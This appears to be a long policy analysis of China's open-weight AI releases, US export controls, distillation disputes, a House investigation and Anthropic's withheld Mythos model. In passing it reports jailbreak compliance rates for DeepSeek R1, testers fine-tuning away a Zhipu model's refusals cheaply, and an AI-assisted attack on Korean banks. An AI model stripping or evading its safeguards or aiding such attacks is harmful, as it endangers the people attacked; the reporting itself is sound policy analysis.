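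Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, considers Xi's line about open source a restatement of existing policy, since a Chinese initiative in 2023 contained almost the same line, though many foreign listeners took it as a promise that the releases would continue. Open models are China's best selling point in the developing countries Xi was addressing, so Sheehan would have expected a fully committed leadership to endorse them more strongly. Xi also quoted an old saying about wise people adapting to change, which Sheehan tentatively reads as keeping other options open.

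Xi's warning about loss of control was newer than the endorsement. Rebecca Arcesati, one of the specialists who wrote for DigiChina, knows of no earlier occasion on which he used the phrase specifically about AI. She and Sheehan both caution that Chinese officials also use such language about state control and malfunctioning industrial machinery, not only about AI that escapes human control altogether. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and security and hasn't decided how to trade one against the other.

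Official enthusiasm lasted through the autumn, although regulators had spent part of the summer discussing export controls on the most advanced weights. In late November the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, celebrated the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to its article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), companies can publish models without sacrificing commercial returns because they can still sell cloud services, software agents and customised versions. The government would have less reason to reassure companies about profits if it regarded the releases mainly as an expensive weapon, but it would also be unlikely to admit that view in a newspaper.

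### The case for economic warfare

Peter Burns, who runs an American organisation that studies unconventional conflict, makes the accusation of economic warfare most directly in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*. American companies expect to recover their training costs by charging per token, and a free model of the same quality prevents that. Burns argues that Chinese companies can afford to give such models away because the government subsidises them and distillation let them copy abilities that Americans had paid to discover. In his account, investors then lose interest in American AI, development slows and China gets a chance to overtake. He compares this to dumping, but says the effect is permanent because nobody can withdraw a published model.

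Burns argues that the timing makes commoditization a weapon, anticipating the objection that new technologies always become cheap commodities eventually. If profits collapsed in 2032, after the American companies had recovered their investment, the industry would simply be maturing, but a collapse now would come during a building boom financed by the expectation of those profits.

The timing of a release affects how much damage it causes, but it is weak evidence of motive, because models go out of date within months and any company that intends to publish one has to do so quickly. The only Chinese authority Burns cites on motive is Sun Tzu. Two of his premises are also weaker than he suggests. K3 was not as good as the best closed models, and its price was close to that of Anthropic's mid-range models.

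*China's AI Heist* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) makes a narrower accusation. It applies the term "economic warfare" to Chinese conduct that goes beyond common research practice, mainly large-scale unauthorised distillation. Such copying may break contracts and deserve penalties, but it also makes a model cheaper to produce, and a cheap model is more likely to be worth publishing for ordinary commercial reasons. Distillation therefore makes a release less likely to be economic warfare under the definition used here.

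Chinese state media sometimes present the releases as an attack on a business model. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) describes them as a direct challenge to the "closed" path of Western companies, which it blames for concentrating AI's benefits in a few countries. Officials evidently don't mind American companies' losses, but it is harder to show that they would give something up to cause them.

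### The companies' own reasons

Zhipu published its models for commercial reasons. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview with Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, who said its main model was closed in 2024. DeepSeek R1 then showed Zhipu's managers that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from paid access. Li compared this to enlarging a cake before taking a bite of it. Publishing the weights also helped Zhipu reach American customers who were unwilling to send their data to a Chinese company's servers, because they could run the models on their own machines.

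In March 2024, before Moonshot had published anything important, its founder Yang Zhilin said that a company with the leading model would probably be irrational to give it away, and that "it's the laggards who might do that instead". Kotasthane and colleagues quote this remark and an August 2025 interview, given after Moonshot had released Kimi K2, in which Yang called openness partly a belief and partly a competitive tactic. He said outsiders did not improve the underlying model much but brought in customers by building products on it, such as an assistant for lawyers.

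Observers disagree about how much the shortage of chips explains China's open releases. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. A company that cannot serve all its potential customers gives up less by letting others run its model. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this as the main explanation. Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese cloud company and has published the most models, while start-ups with far less computing power often tried to charge for closed models first. They also point to idle data centres in China. Luong notes that data centres in the provinces with cheap electricity were only 20 to 30% full.

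Both sides are probably right about different companies. Idle processors in Gansu don't help Moonshot if they are too slow or too poorly connected to run K3, and Moonshot had to turn away subscribers in July 2026. A shortage of usable processors can explain why a start-up loses so little by publishing its models, but it can't explain why Alibaba publishes its own.

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models increase demand for computing, which the company rents out. But Alibaba kept one of its strongest models, Qwen 3 Max, closed and sold access to it. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that engineers wanted to release weights in full while managers cared more about the revenue from paid access, a dispute that may have contributed to the departure of the cloud division's technology chief. In July, however, the company promised to publish Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion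 parameters.

ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed, although it has published smaller ones. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, published its Ernie 4.5 series in June 2025 under pressure from free competitors. If the government had ordered Chinese companies to open their models as part of a campaign against American ones, it probably would not have exempted ByteDance or let Alibaba's managers argue about revenue.

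### Five explanations and two loops

Kotasthane and colleagues collect five explanations for the releases:

- Distillation and efficient designs make Chinese models cheap to train.
- Strong open models bring China prestige.
- Free models reduce American companies' revenue.
- The state can absorb the cost, because capital controls keep households' savings in state-dominated banks that lend cheaply to favoured industries.
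- Free models increase demand for other things China sells, from cloud computing to solar panels.

The first and fourth explanations rest on opposite assumptions, since a state has little cost to absorb if the models are cheap. Kotasthane and colleagues think both are partly true. They conclude that China has more reasons to support openness than it needs, so the policy should last. This also weakens the case that the releases are economic warfare. Only the third explanation depends on a rival's loss, so if the others are enough, the government would support the releases even if American companies lost nothing.

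The fourth explanation also shows how foreign companies can suffer without anyone planning it. When Beijing signals that an industry matters, cheap loans become available, too many companies enter and prices collapse, as happened with solar panels and electric cars. By early 2026, developers had registered 820 language models with China's internet regulator. Many of those companies were competing to survive, and publishing a model was one way to get noticed.

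Luong describes two feedback loops through which China could gain at home even if its models never quite match the best American ones. In the first, developers download a Chinese model, adapt it and publish their versions, and other laboratories learn from the results. Developers had published more than 100,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen by the end of 2025. In the second, factories, warehouses and robot makers use small adapted models in their work, which produces data that nobody can collect from the internet and that help train better models for the same work. A factory in Guangdong used data from its cameras to improve inspection, which reduced equipment repairs by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. Neither loop requires the newest chips, so American export controls barely affect them.

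In the second loop, the publisher gets no data from people who download its weights. People's Daily reports that BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, built its own model from domestic open models and its production data. BOE does not have to share what it learned with the developers of those models. The loop therefore benefits Chinese manufacturers more reliably than it benefits Alibaba or Moonshot, which is one reason a government might want more openness than the companies would choose.

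Luong does not settle whether China prefers openness or was forced into it. She finds that downloads had not yet led to popular products. According to a RAND estimate she cites, American services received 93% of visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese language models in August 2025. The number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. Luong connects this growth with state support, but open models had already overtaken closed Chinese models in 2023, two years before the AI+ plan.

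### Influence in developing countries

Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, joint centres for applying AI and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. China also founded a World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries. Free models make these offers more attractive because a government that cannot afford American prices can download a Chinese model the same day.

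*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's support for open models with its sale of telephone networks abroad. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state-backed credit for a national network, without the demands for economic reform that Western lenders made. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded huge contracts without competition and had become dependent on one supplier, so it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. The United States has also had trouble ending its reliance on Chinese suppliers. Removing their equipment from rural American networks will cost almost $5 billion, and the work is unfinished.

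A supplier gains less power over a ministry from a model file than from a telephone exchange, because the ministry can keep using the model without the supplier's help. Sharma thinks the dependence will come from what surrounds the model, such as Chinese chips, cloud services, trained engineers and, above all, the next version. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that accept the models to accept Chinese technical standards too, and calls this "using technology to carry rules".

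So far the influence is limited. Malaysia announced a national AI system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Singapore's national programme built a regional language model on Qwen, but Southeast Asian developers also use American models to avoid depending on either country. Many African projects run on American clouds. Sharma herself calls a ministry a shopper if it could retrain on an American model next quarter. Sheehan suspects that China will deliver less than it did under the Belt and Road Initiative, its foreign infrastructure programme, because its economy is weaker and its government has less money. If Xi's 5,000 places mean 5,000 people, that is a thousand people a year for the entire developing world.

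### A decision rule

These gains and costs fit into one inequality. Supporting a release pays for a government when

*H* + *wL* + *G* > *C* + *D* + *xM*.

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | Gain to home companies that sell complements, such as cloud computing | 20 |
| *L* | Loss to the rival country | 50 |
| *w* | Weight the government puts on that loss, where 0 means indifference | 0.2 |
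| *G* | Influence abroad | 5 |
| *C* | Subsidy | 10 |
| *D* | Revenue lost by home companies that sell models | 8 |
| *M* | Harm from misuse worldwide | 100 |
| *x* | Share of that harm that falls on the releasing country | varies |

The notation differs slightly from the earlier definition of economic warfare. The full cost was *C* and is now *C* + *D* + *xM*, and the value the government places on the rival's loss was *L* and is now *wL*. The example assumes that home companies save nothing by using the free model.

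With these numbers, the left side is 20 + 10 + 5, or 35. The right side is 18 plus the country's share of the harm. Release therefore benefits the country on balance as long as *x* is below 0.17.

If the government gave no weight to the rival's loss, the left side would fall to 25 and release would be worthwhile only while *x* was below 0.07. Suppose *x* is 0.15. The costs are then 33, so release brings a net gain of 2 if the rival's loss counts and a net loss of 8 if it doesn't. A government that supports this release is engaged in economic warfare by the definition used here. If *x* were 0.05, the costs would be 23 and release would be worthwhile even without counting the rival's loss. It would therefore not be economic warfare, although the rival would still lose 50.

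Small changes in the other numbers can reverse the conclusion. For example, if the company would have published anyway, the government only has to permit the release and pays no subsidy.

| Case | Gains | Costs before misuse | Release pays while *x* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy, rival's loss counts | 35 | 18 | 0.17 |
| Subsidy, rival's loss ignored | 25 | 18 | 0.07 |
| No subsidy, rival's loss ignored | 25 | 8 | 0.17 |

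In this example the subsidy happens to equal the value placed on the rival's loss, so removing both does not change the limit. A release at *x* = 0.15 would then be worthwhile without any hostile motive. The same would be true if the subsidy remained but home factories saved 10 by using the model, because the gains would be 35 and the costs 33. Luong's second loop describes this kind of saving.

The rule also shows why a release can be sensible for one country and bad for the world. At *x* = 0.15, the releasing country bears 15 of the 100 in misuse harm and everybody else bears 85. A purely self-interested government would ignore that 85, along with foreign users' savings. *M* should include only marginal risk, so it is smaller when someone else has already published something similar.

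### What the evidence says about each term

Company accounts are a partial guide to *H*. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% year over year in the quarter ending September 2025, and its AI-related revenue at least doubled. Some of that growth came from developers who used free Qwen models on Alibaba's computers, but the company also sells closed models and does not report the two separately. Alibaba earns nothing when foreign developers run Qwen on American clouds. *H* is clearly positive for China as a whole, and it goes mostly to a few large companies.

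A start-up that publishes its models seems to lose little revenue (*D*), or even to gain some. Moonshot's revenue from paid access reportedly tripled after it released K3, according to Sharma. Losses at other Chinese developers also count, and investors evidently expected K3 to cost Zhipu and MiniMax a great deal. Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, expects the pressure to close models to grow as training gets more expensive.

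Most of the known subsidies would exist even if every Chinese model were closed, so only a small part of them counts toward *C*. This counts against the charge of warfare, since a government that spends little on a release needs little in return. The rival's loss, *L*, has been moderate so far and consists mostly of routine work that went to cheaper models and some price cuts. *G* is positive and could grow, but the influence is not worth much yet because a ministry can shed it by switching models.

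Nobody can observe *w* directly. Webster allows that Beijing may enjoy hitting back at a country that restricts its access to chips, but it could enjoy a rival's loss and still have a *w* too small to change any decision. Better evidence would be a release that made no sense unless the government paid for it, such as ByteDance being compensated for publishing its best Doubao model when Chinese industry already had free models as good. No such case is publicly known.

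Beijing probably considers *x* low. China has about 17% of the world's people, so harm spread evenly would put *x* at about 0.17. (The match with the limit in the example is a coincidence.) Webster gives three reasons to expect a lower figure: people in China must prove their identity to use the main online platforms, the state monitors their activity there, and the strongest models need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that hardly anyone who might threaten China could run such a model at scale, apart from the United States, which has better ones.

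These protections work best against political dissent inside China and do much less against a foreign criminal who uses a Chinese model to break into a Chinese bank. The hardware barrier is also falling, since Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers. Webster thinks it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests will eventually push Beijing towards control. As models get more capable, both *x* and *M* could rise, and Xi's remarks about loss of control suggest the leadership has begun to take this risk seriously.

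On present evidence, supporting openness is probably worthwhile for China even with *w* at zero. The subsidies tied to it are small, the companies mostly want to publish anyway, and Chinese industry benefits. The policy as a whole is therefore probably not economic warfare in the sense used here, though a particular release could still be.

The balance can change even if Beijing's aims stay the same. Kotasthane and colleagues expect gradual restrictions from about late 2028, after three developments. A few large companies will have replaced the hundreds of competitors, making the industry easier to coordinate. Foreign customers will have come to rely on Chinese cloud services, so Alibaba could start charging for models without losing those customers. Developers elsewhere will be publishing models good enough to keep American prices down, so another free Chinese model would add almost nothing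 to *L*.

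## American export controls and Chinese models anyone can download

Since 2022, the United States has tried to keep China from building strong AI models. On 7 October that year, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. American officials feared that the Chinese army and security services would use AI trained on American hardware.

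The rules have changed often since then. Nvidia designed a chip called the H800 to stay just under the first limits, mainly by slowing the links between chips. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on about 2,000 of them. The Commerce Department extended the limits to cover the H800 in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which calculates slowly but moves data fast, so it runs models well but trains them poorly. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government got a quarter of the revenue.

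### Training, serving and possessing a model

Training a model, serving it to many users and storing a copy take very different amounts of hardware. Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at each step, roughly illustrates the difference.

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token of data. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

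The export controls cover Nvidia's H100 chip, which in practice performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. At that rate, 6,000 H100s could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. Experiments and failed runs would require many more chips.

Serving a model takes about two operations per active parameter for every token. Programmers with AI assistants can easily use 100,000 tokens a day, and ten million people using that many would need a trillion tokens a day. Chips work less efficiently when serving users than when training a model. If each H100 performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the service would need about 24,000 of them for as long as it runs.

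Anyone with a large enough disk can store K3, which takes up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter. A fast office connection can download it in about three hours.

| | Hardware for K3 (rough estimate) | What chip controls do | What publication changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6,000 H100s for three months | Make it slower and dearer in China | Nobody else has to repeat it |
| Serving ten million heavy users | 24,000 H100s permanently | Limit how many users a Chinese company can serve | Cloud companies elsewhere can serve it on their own chips |
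| Possessing | A 1.4-terabyte disk | Nothing | Anyone can have a copy |

Publishing a model's weights therefore defeats any attempt to control who has them. It also lets the developer get around its own shortage of chips for serving the model, but it doesn't help the developer train its next one. Similarly, Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

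A criminal who wants K3 for private use needs far less computing power than a company with ten million customers. Renting the 64 processors that Moonshot recommends would cost $128 an hour, at $2 per processor. Controls on bulk chip purchases can't prevent misuse on that scale.

### The Diffusion rule

The Biden administration extended the controls to model weights in January 2025, its last week in office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion let about 18 allies buy chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept the near-ban for China and Russia. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the estimated training compute of K3.

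Cheung and Wang point out that the rule did not restrict published weights. The Commerce Department had decided that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because the best closed models were stronger. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one.

That second exemption applied the idea of marginal risk. It meant that any company in the world could have loosened American controls by publishing a strong enough model. For example, if a Chinese company had released a model that matched an American closed model, the American model would no longer have required a licence.

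The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It objected to the paperwork and to the rule's second-tier treatment of friendly countries. According to Cheung and Wang, no other control on model weights had replaced it by August 2026. If the rule had survived, an American company would have needed a licence to put a copy of its best closed model on a server in Shenzhen, but the rule would not have changed the spread of open Chinese models such as R1 and K3.

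### Published technology and *Bernstein v. United States*

The exemption for published weights follows a much older principle that American export rules do not apply to published technology or software, meaning anything made available to the public without limits on passing it on. An engineer who needs a licence to send unpublished chip designs to a Chinese company can legally post them online, unless secrecy laws or contracts forbid it. The Chinese legal scholars whom Cheung and Wang quote conclude that uploading weights to Hugging Face counts as publication, so American regulators have no good way to stop the weights from spreading.

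Export controls govern what leaves the United States, and Chinese model weights come from China. The US government could press Hugging Face, an American company, to remove them, but users could still get them from ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba.

Congress could remove the exemption for weights published by Americans, but publishers would probably challenge the law as a violation of free speech. Their best-known precedent concerns encryption, which the government treated as a munition in the early 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and the trial judge ruled that source code is speech and that the government could not make him ask permission to publish it. In May 1999 the federal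 appeals court for the western states agreed by two votes to one.

*Bernstein v. United States* protects model weights less than people often assume, because the appeals court withdrew its opinion a few months after issuing it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court held that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the Constitution protects source code.

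The judges in *Bernstein* also relied on the fact that cryptographers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Nobody reads 2.8 trillion parameters that way, so a court might treat weights more like a machine than a text. The judges objected above all to the officials' unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper court review, so a narrower law with clear criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal might survive. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because of what the program did.

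A ban on downloading Chinese models would raise a First Amendment question about what Americans may receive from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In January 2025 the court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, citing the data it collected on Americans. Weights on an American company's servers send nothing to their developer, so that reasoning would be hard to extend to them. The government takes much less legal risk when it decides which models its own agencies and contractors may use.

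### Whether the chip controls still bind

Chinese founders say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors that China had 5% of America's computing power, and also said that this put China two years behind. Cheung and Wang report that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in January 2026 that the gap might not have narrowed at all, in either computing power or model quality. Founders raising money have a reason to stress how much more computing power they could use, but outside estimates also show a large gap.

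Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each one is weaker. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI therefore expected Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power. Liang estimated that four Huawei chips do the work of one Nvidia chip.

Epoch then used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so they attribute the gap to its chips, which the controls have kept slower and less efficient.

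Comparing two sites cannot show a country's total computing capacity, and the gap between them matters less for some purposes than for others. If 6,000 H100s are enough to train a model like K3, a company can do so without Colossus 2. It would need that much capacity to run many experiments at once, train a model several times larger, or serve a very large number of customers. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3's launch, which is consistent with having enough computing to train the model but too little to serve everyone who wanted it.

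Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. Renting a processor in Malaysia is not an export, because the processor stays there. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post estimate that foreign clouds give China computing power equal to a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million is more than 160 times the number in the K3 example, though many companies share that computing power and use it for much besides training.

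The controls seem to slow Chinese companies, particularly in serving customers, but leave several of them enough computing power to train strong models. Start-ups that are short of chips lose less by publishing their models, so the controls could weaken Chinese models while leading companies to publish more of them.

### The distillation dispute

American companies and officials also blame copying for the small gap between Chinese and American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

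The White House took up the accusation. In a memo of 23 April, its science office said there was "nothing open about supposedly open models" made by such copying (quoted in a letter to Airbnb from the House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). On 22 July, after K3's launch, the office's director said that Moonshot might have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation and had trained models on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). In September three American security agencies judged that six leading Chinese developers had run distillation campaigns on an industrial scale, and that the Chinese government probably knew about them.

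DeepSeek had already answered a similar accusation from OpenAI in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. The company said R1 had not learned to reason by copying OpenAI's models, although its training data from the web would have included some text those models had generated. Other critics replied that American companies had trained on millions of books and web pages without asking their authors. Zuckerberg makes a version of this argument when he defends learning from anything one can observe.

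The small volume of data is one reason to doubt that distillation explains the catch-up. If an average exchange has 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges alleged by Anthropic total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 30 trillion assumed for K3. But a small amount of data can have a large effect late in training, when a model learns how to reason and use tools. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples in one such stage of R1's training, a twentieth of the number of alleged exchanges. Distillation could therefore have saved Chinese companies a lot of work at that stage, but it could not have replaced the first and largest stage, for which they needed chips.

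Copying alone does not explain the ranking of the companies well either. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax took by far the most from Claude, but Moonshot later built the better model. Cheung and Wang note that K3 beat every rival on a website-coding leaderboard based on blind tests by developers. Models trained only on another model's answers rarely overtake it. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, an article from Just Security, argues that copying explains less and less of Chinese industry in general, but it gives no figures for AI. Chinese developers also buy training data legally, reportedly including about $500 million worth a year from American data-labelling companies.

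*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on China's access to American technology, describes how Washington and the American labs moved in November 2026 against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. Chinese models may now fall as much as nine months behind, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). If they do, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from the limits on distillation and how much from the lack of chips.

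### The House investigation

Two House committees have looked instead at American companies that use Chinese models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, in April 2026, and to the delivery company DoorDash in July.

The letter to Airbnb listed three dangers. First, Chinese law requires models to follow the Communist Party's line on political topics. Second, the models are easier to misuse. In American government tests, DeepSeek R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common jailbreaking tricks, compared with 8% for similar American models. Third, a company that sends requests to a Chinese developer's servers exposes its customers' data.

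Some of these dangers matter less for Airbnb's use of Chinese models. Airbnb ran adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on an American provider's servers, so no data had to go to China. The help R1 gives hackers endangers the people they attack more than it endangers Airbnb's customers. The chairmen had better evidence of a danger to programmers, because the security company CrowdStrike had found that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when a request mentioned topics that Beijing censors. The chairmen assumed that Qwen had the same weakness because Alibaba must obey the same laws, but they cited no test of it.

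The chairmen published their report on 20 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), they found that:

- Airbnb's assistant, built on Qwen, handled about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another adapted model summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, its main model, on one of Moonshot's, which became public only after an outside developer noticed.
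- DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to substantial use, by which it meant at least $5,000 in computing costs. Replacing one of them could take up to six months, though it could move most other uses almost at once.

Airbnb replied that most of its AI runs on American models, according to 商傳媒's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

The chairmen's foreword compares the models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that rural carriers bought because it was cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) considers models harder to trace than that equipment, because people can download one, rename it and build it into another product, and Composer 2 supports that claim. DoorDash's answers suggest that replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing a telephone network.

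The report also accuses China of a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. It says that leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing, and that "the monetization phase has begun", with new licences that require some large users to negotiate terms. This is close to an accusation of predatory pricing. Under the definition used here, it counts against calling the releases economic warfare, because the income Chinese companies expect to earn later would benefit China whatever happens to OpenAI. So far the income from these users is small, and Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer.

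The chairmen's 12 recommendations start with building an American alternative. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists others, including a standard for tracing where models come from, a "bill of materials" that names the AI inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen did not recommend banning Chinese models for ordinary businesses.

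The administration has been just as cautious. In October it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that in November officials were considering whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using the models without angering industry or Beijing, but the Chinese embassy objected that Washington was politicizing trade and technology.

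Officials had earlier considered adding more Chinese labs to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes this as a way to block American access to the labs' technology. However, the list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, and anyone can still download models from Zhipu, which has been on the list since January 2025.

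### The case for American open models

The other American response to Chinese open models is to offer better ones. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading open models "founded on American values". It let each developer decide whether to publish its models and proposed easier access to computing for start-ups and universities. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the Allen Institute for AI $152 million over five years to build open models for science. That is less than the roughly $200 million that Kotasthane and colleagues estimate for training one leading open model in 2026.

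The results have been modest. The best American open model came tenth in the ranking the House committees used, behind six Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the three most used models on OpenRouter in October 2026 were all Chinese. Garbarino and Moolenaar therefore asked Trump to give developers of American open models access to federal computers and to make government agencies use their products. In September, Congress had advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) also calls for an American alternative.

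Government computers and guaranteed customers would help make up for the sales a company like Meta loses by publishing its best models. They would also make the American releases state-backed in the sense used here, and more directly than most Chinese ones.

Some people in Washington want to restrict American open releases because users can remove the safeguards. Just Security opposes this because most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to build a leading model, so they would build on Chinese ones. That is probably right about market share, but it doesn't answer the safety argument, because a dangerous American model is still dangerous when a Chinese one is available. How much danger the American model adds depends on how far ahead of the Chinese one it is.

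Support for American open models also works against the other controls. Chinese companies can download an American open model, study it and train their own models on its answers without using fraudulent accounts. If the model is as good as the best closed ones, they get for free a model that the chip controls were meant to make expensive to develop.

### How far each measure reaches abroad

| Measure | Effect outside the United States |
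|---|---|
| Chip controls | Later and fewer Chinese models for everyone, but no effect on those already published |
| Licences for closed weights (withdrawn in 2025) | Would keep copies off foreign servers until an open model became as good |
| Blocking distillation | Slower progress for Chinese developers, if every leading lab takes part |
| Limits on American use of Chinese models | Almost none |
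| Support for American open models | Foreign users get an alternative, and so do criminals |

Limits on American use could have an effect abroad if allies copied them, and the chairmen want to work with allies. The United States has already shown in Malaysia that it can push a government away from Chinese AI. But a poor country that gives up a free Chinese model needs an affordable replacement, so diplomatic pressure will probably work only if good American open models are available.

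None of this stops a foreign attacker who already has the weights. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A rule about what Airbnb may install would not have prevented this attack, and an American open model of the same ability might have worked just as well.

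The chip controls and the measures against distillation can at least delay the next, more capable model, which is useful if banks and software companies use the time to repair their systems. But the committee's report suggests the delay can be short. By September 2026, Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as an American model that, five months earlier, its developer had considered too dangerous to release. With an estimated $4,400 of computing, testers cut the share of harmful requests the Zhipu model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

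## Claude Mythos: what withholding a model achieves when open models follow

Zhipu's release had caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, an American model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and it wanted the makers of important software to repair their products first. The plan could work only if those repairs reached users before an open model with the same abilities was released.

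### Who got Mythos and what they repaired

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

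Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use. In June it added about 150 organisations in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, so at most about one in a thousand of those had access. That share understates the importance of the organisations chosen, because many others depend on their software.

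By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software went more slowly. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that maintainers had repaired 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws the company had told them about. The true share was probably higher, because many of the reports were only weeks old and maintainers do not announce every repair. But some volunteer maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because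 they could not keep up. Companies repaired over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, using a weaker model available to any business customer.

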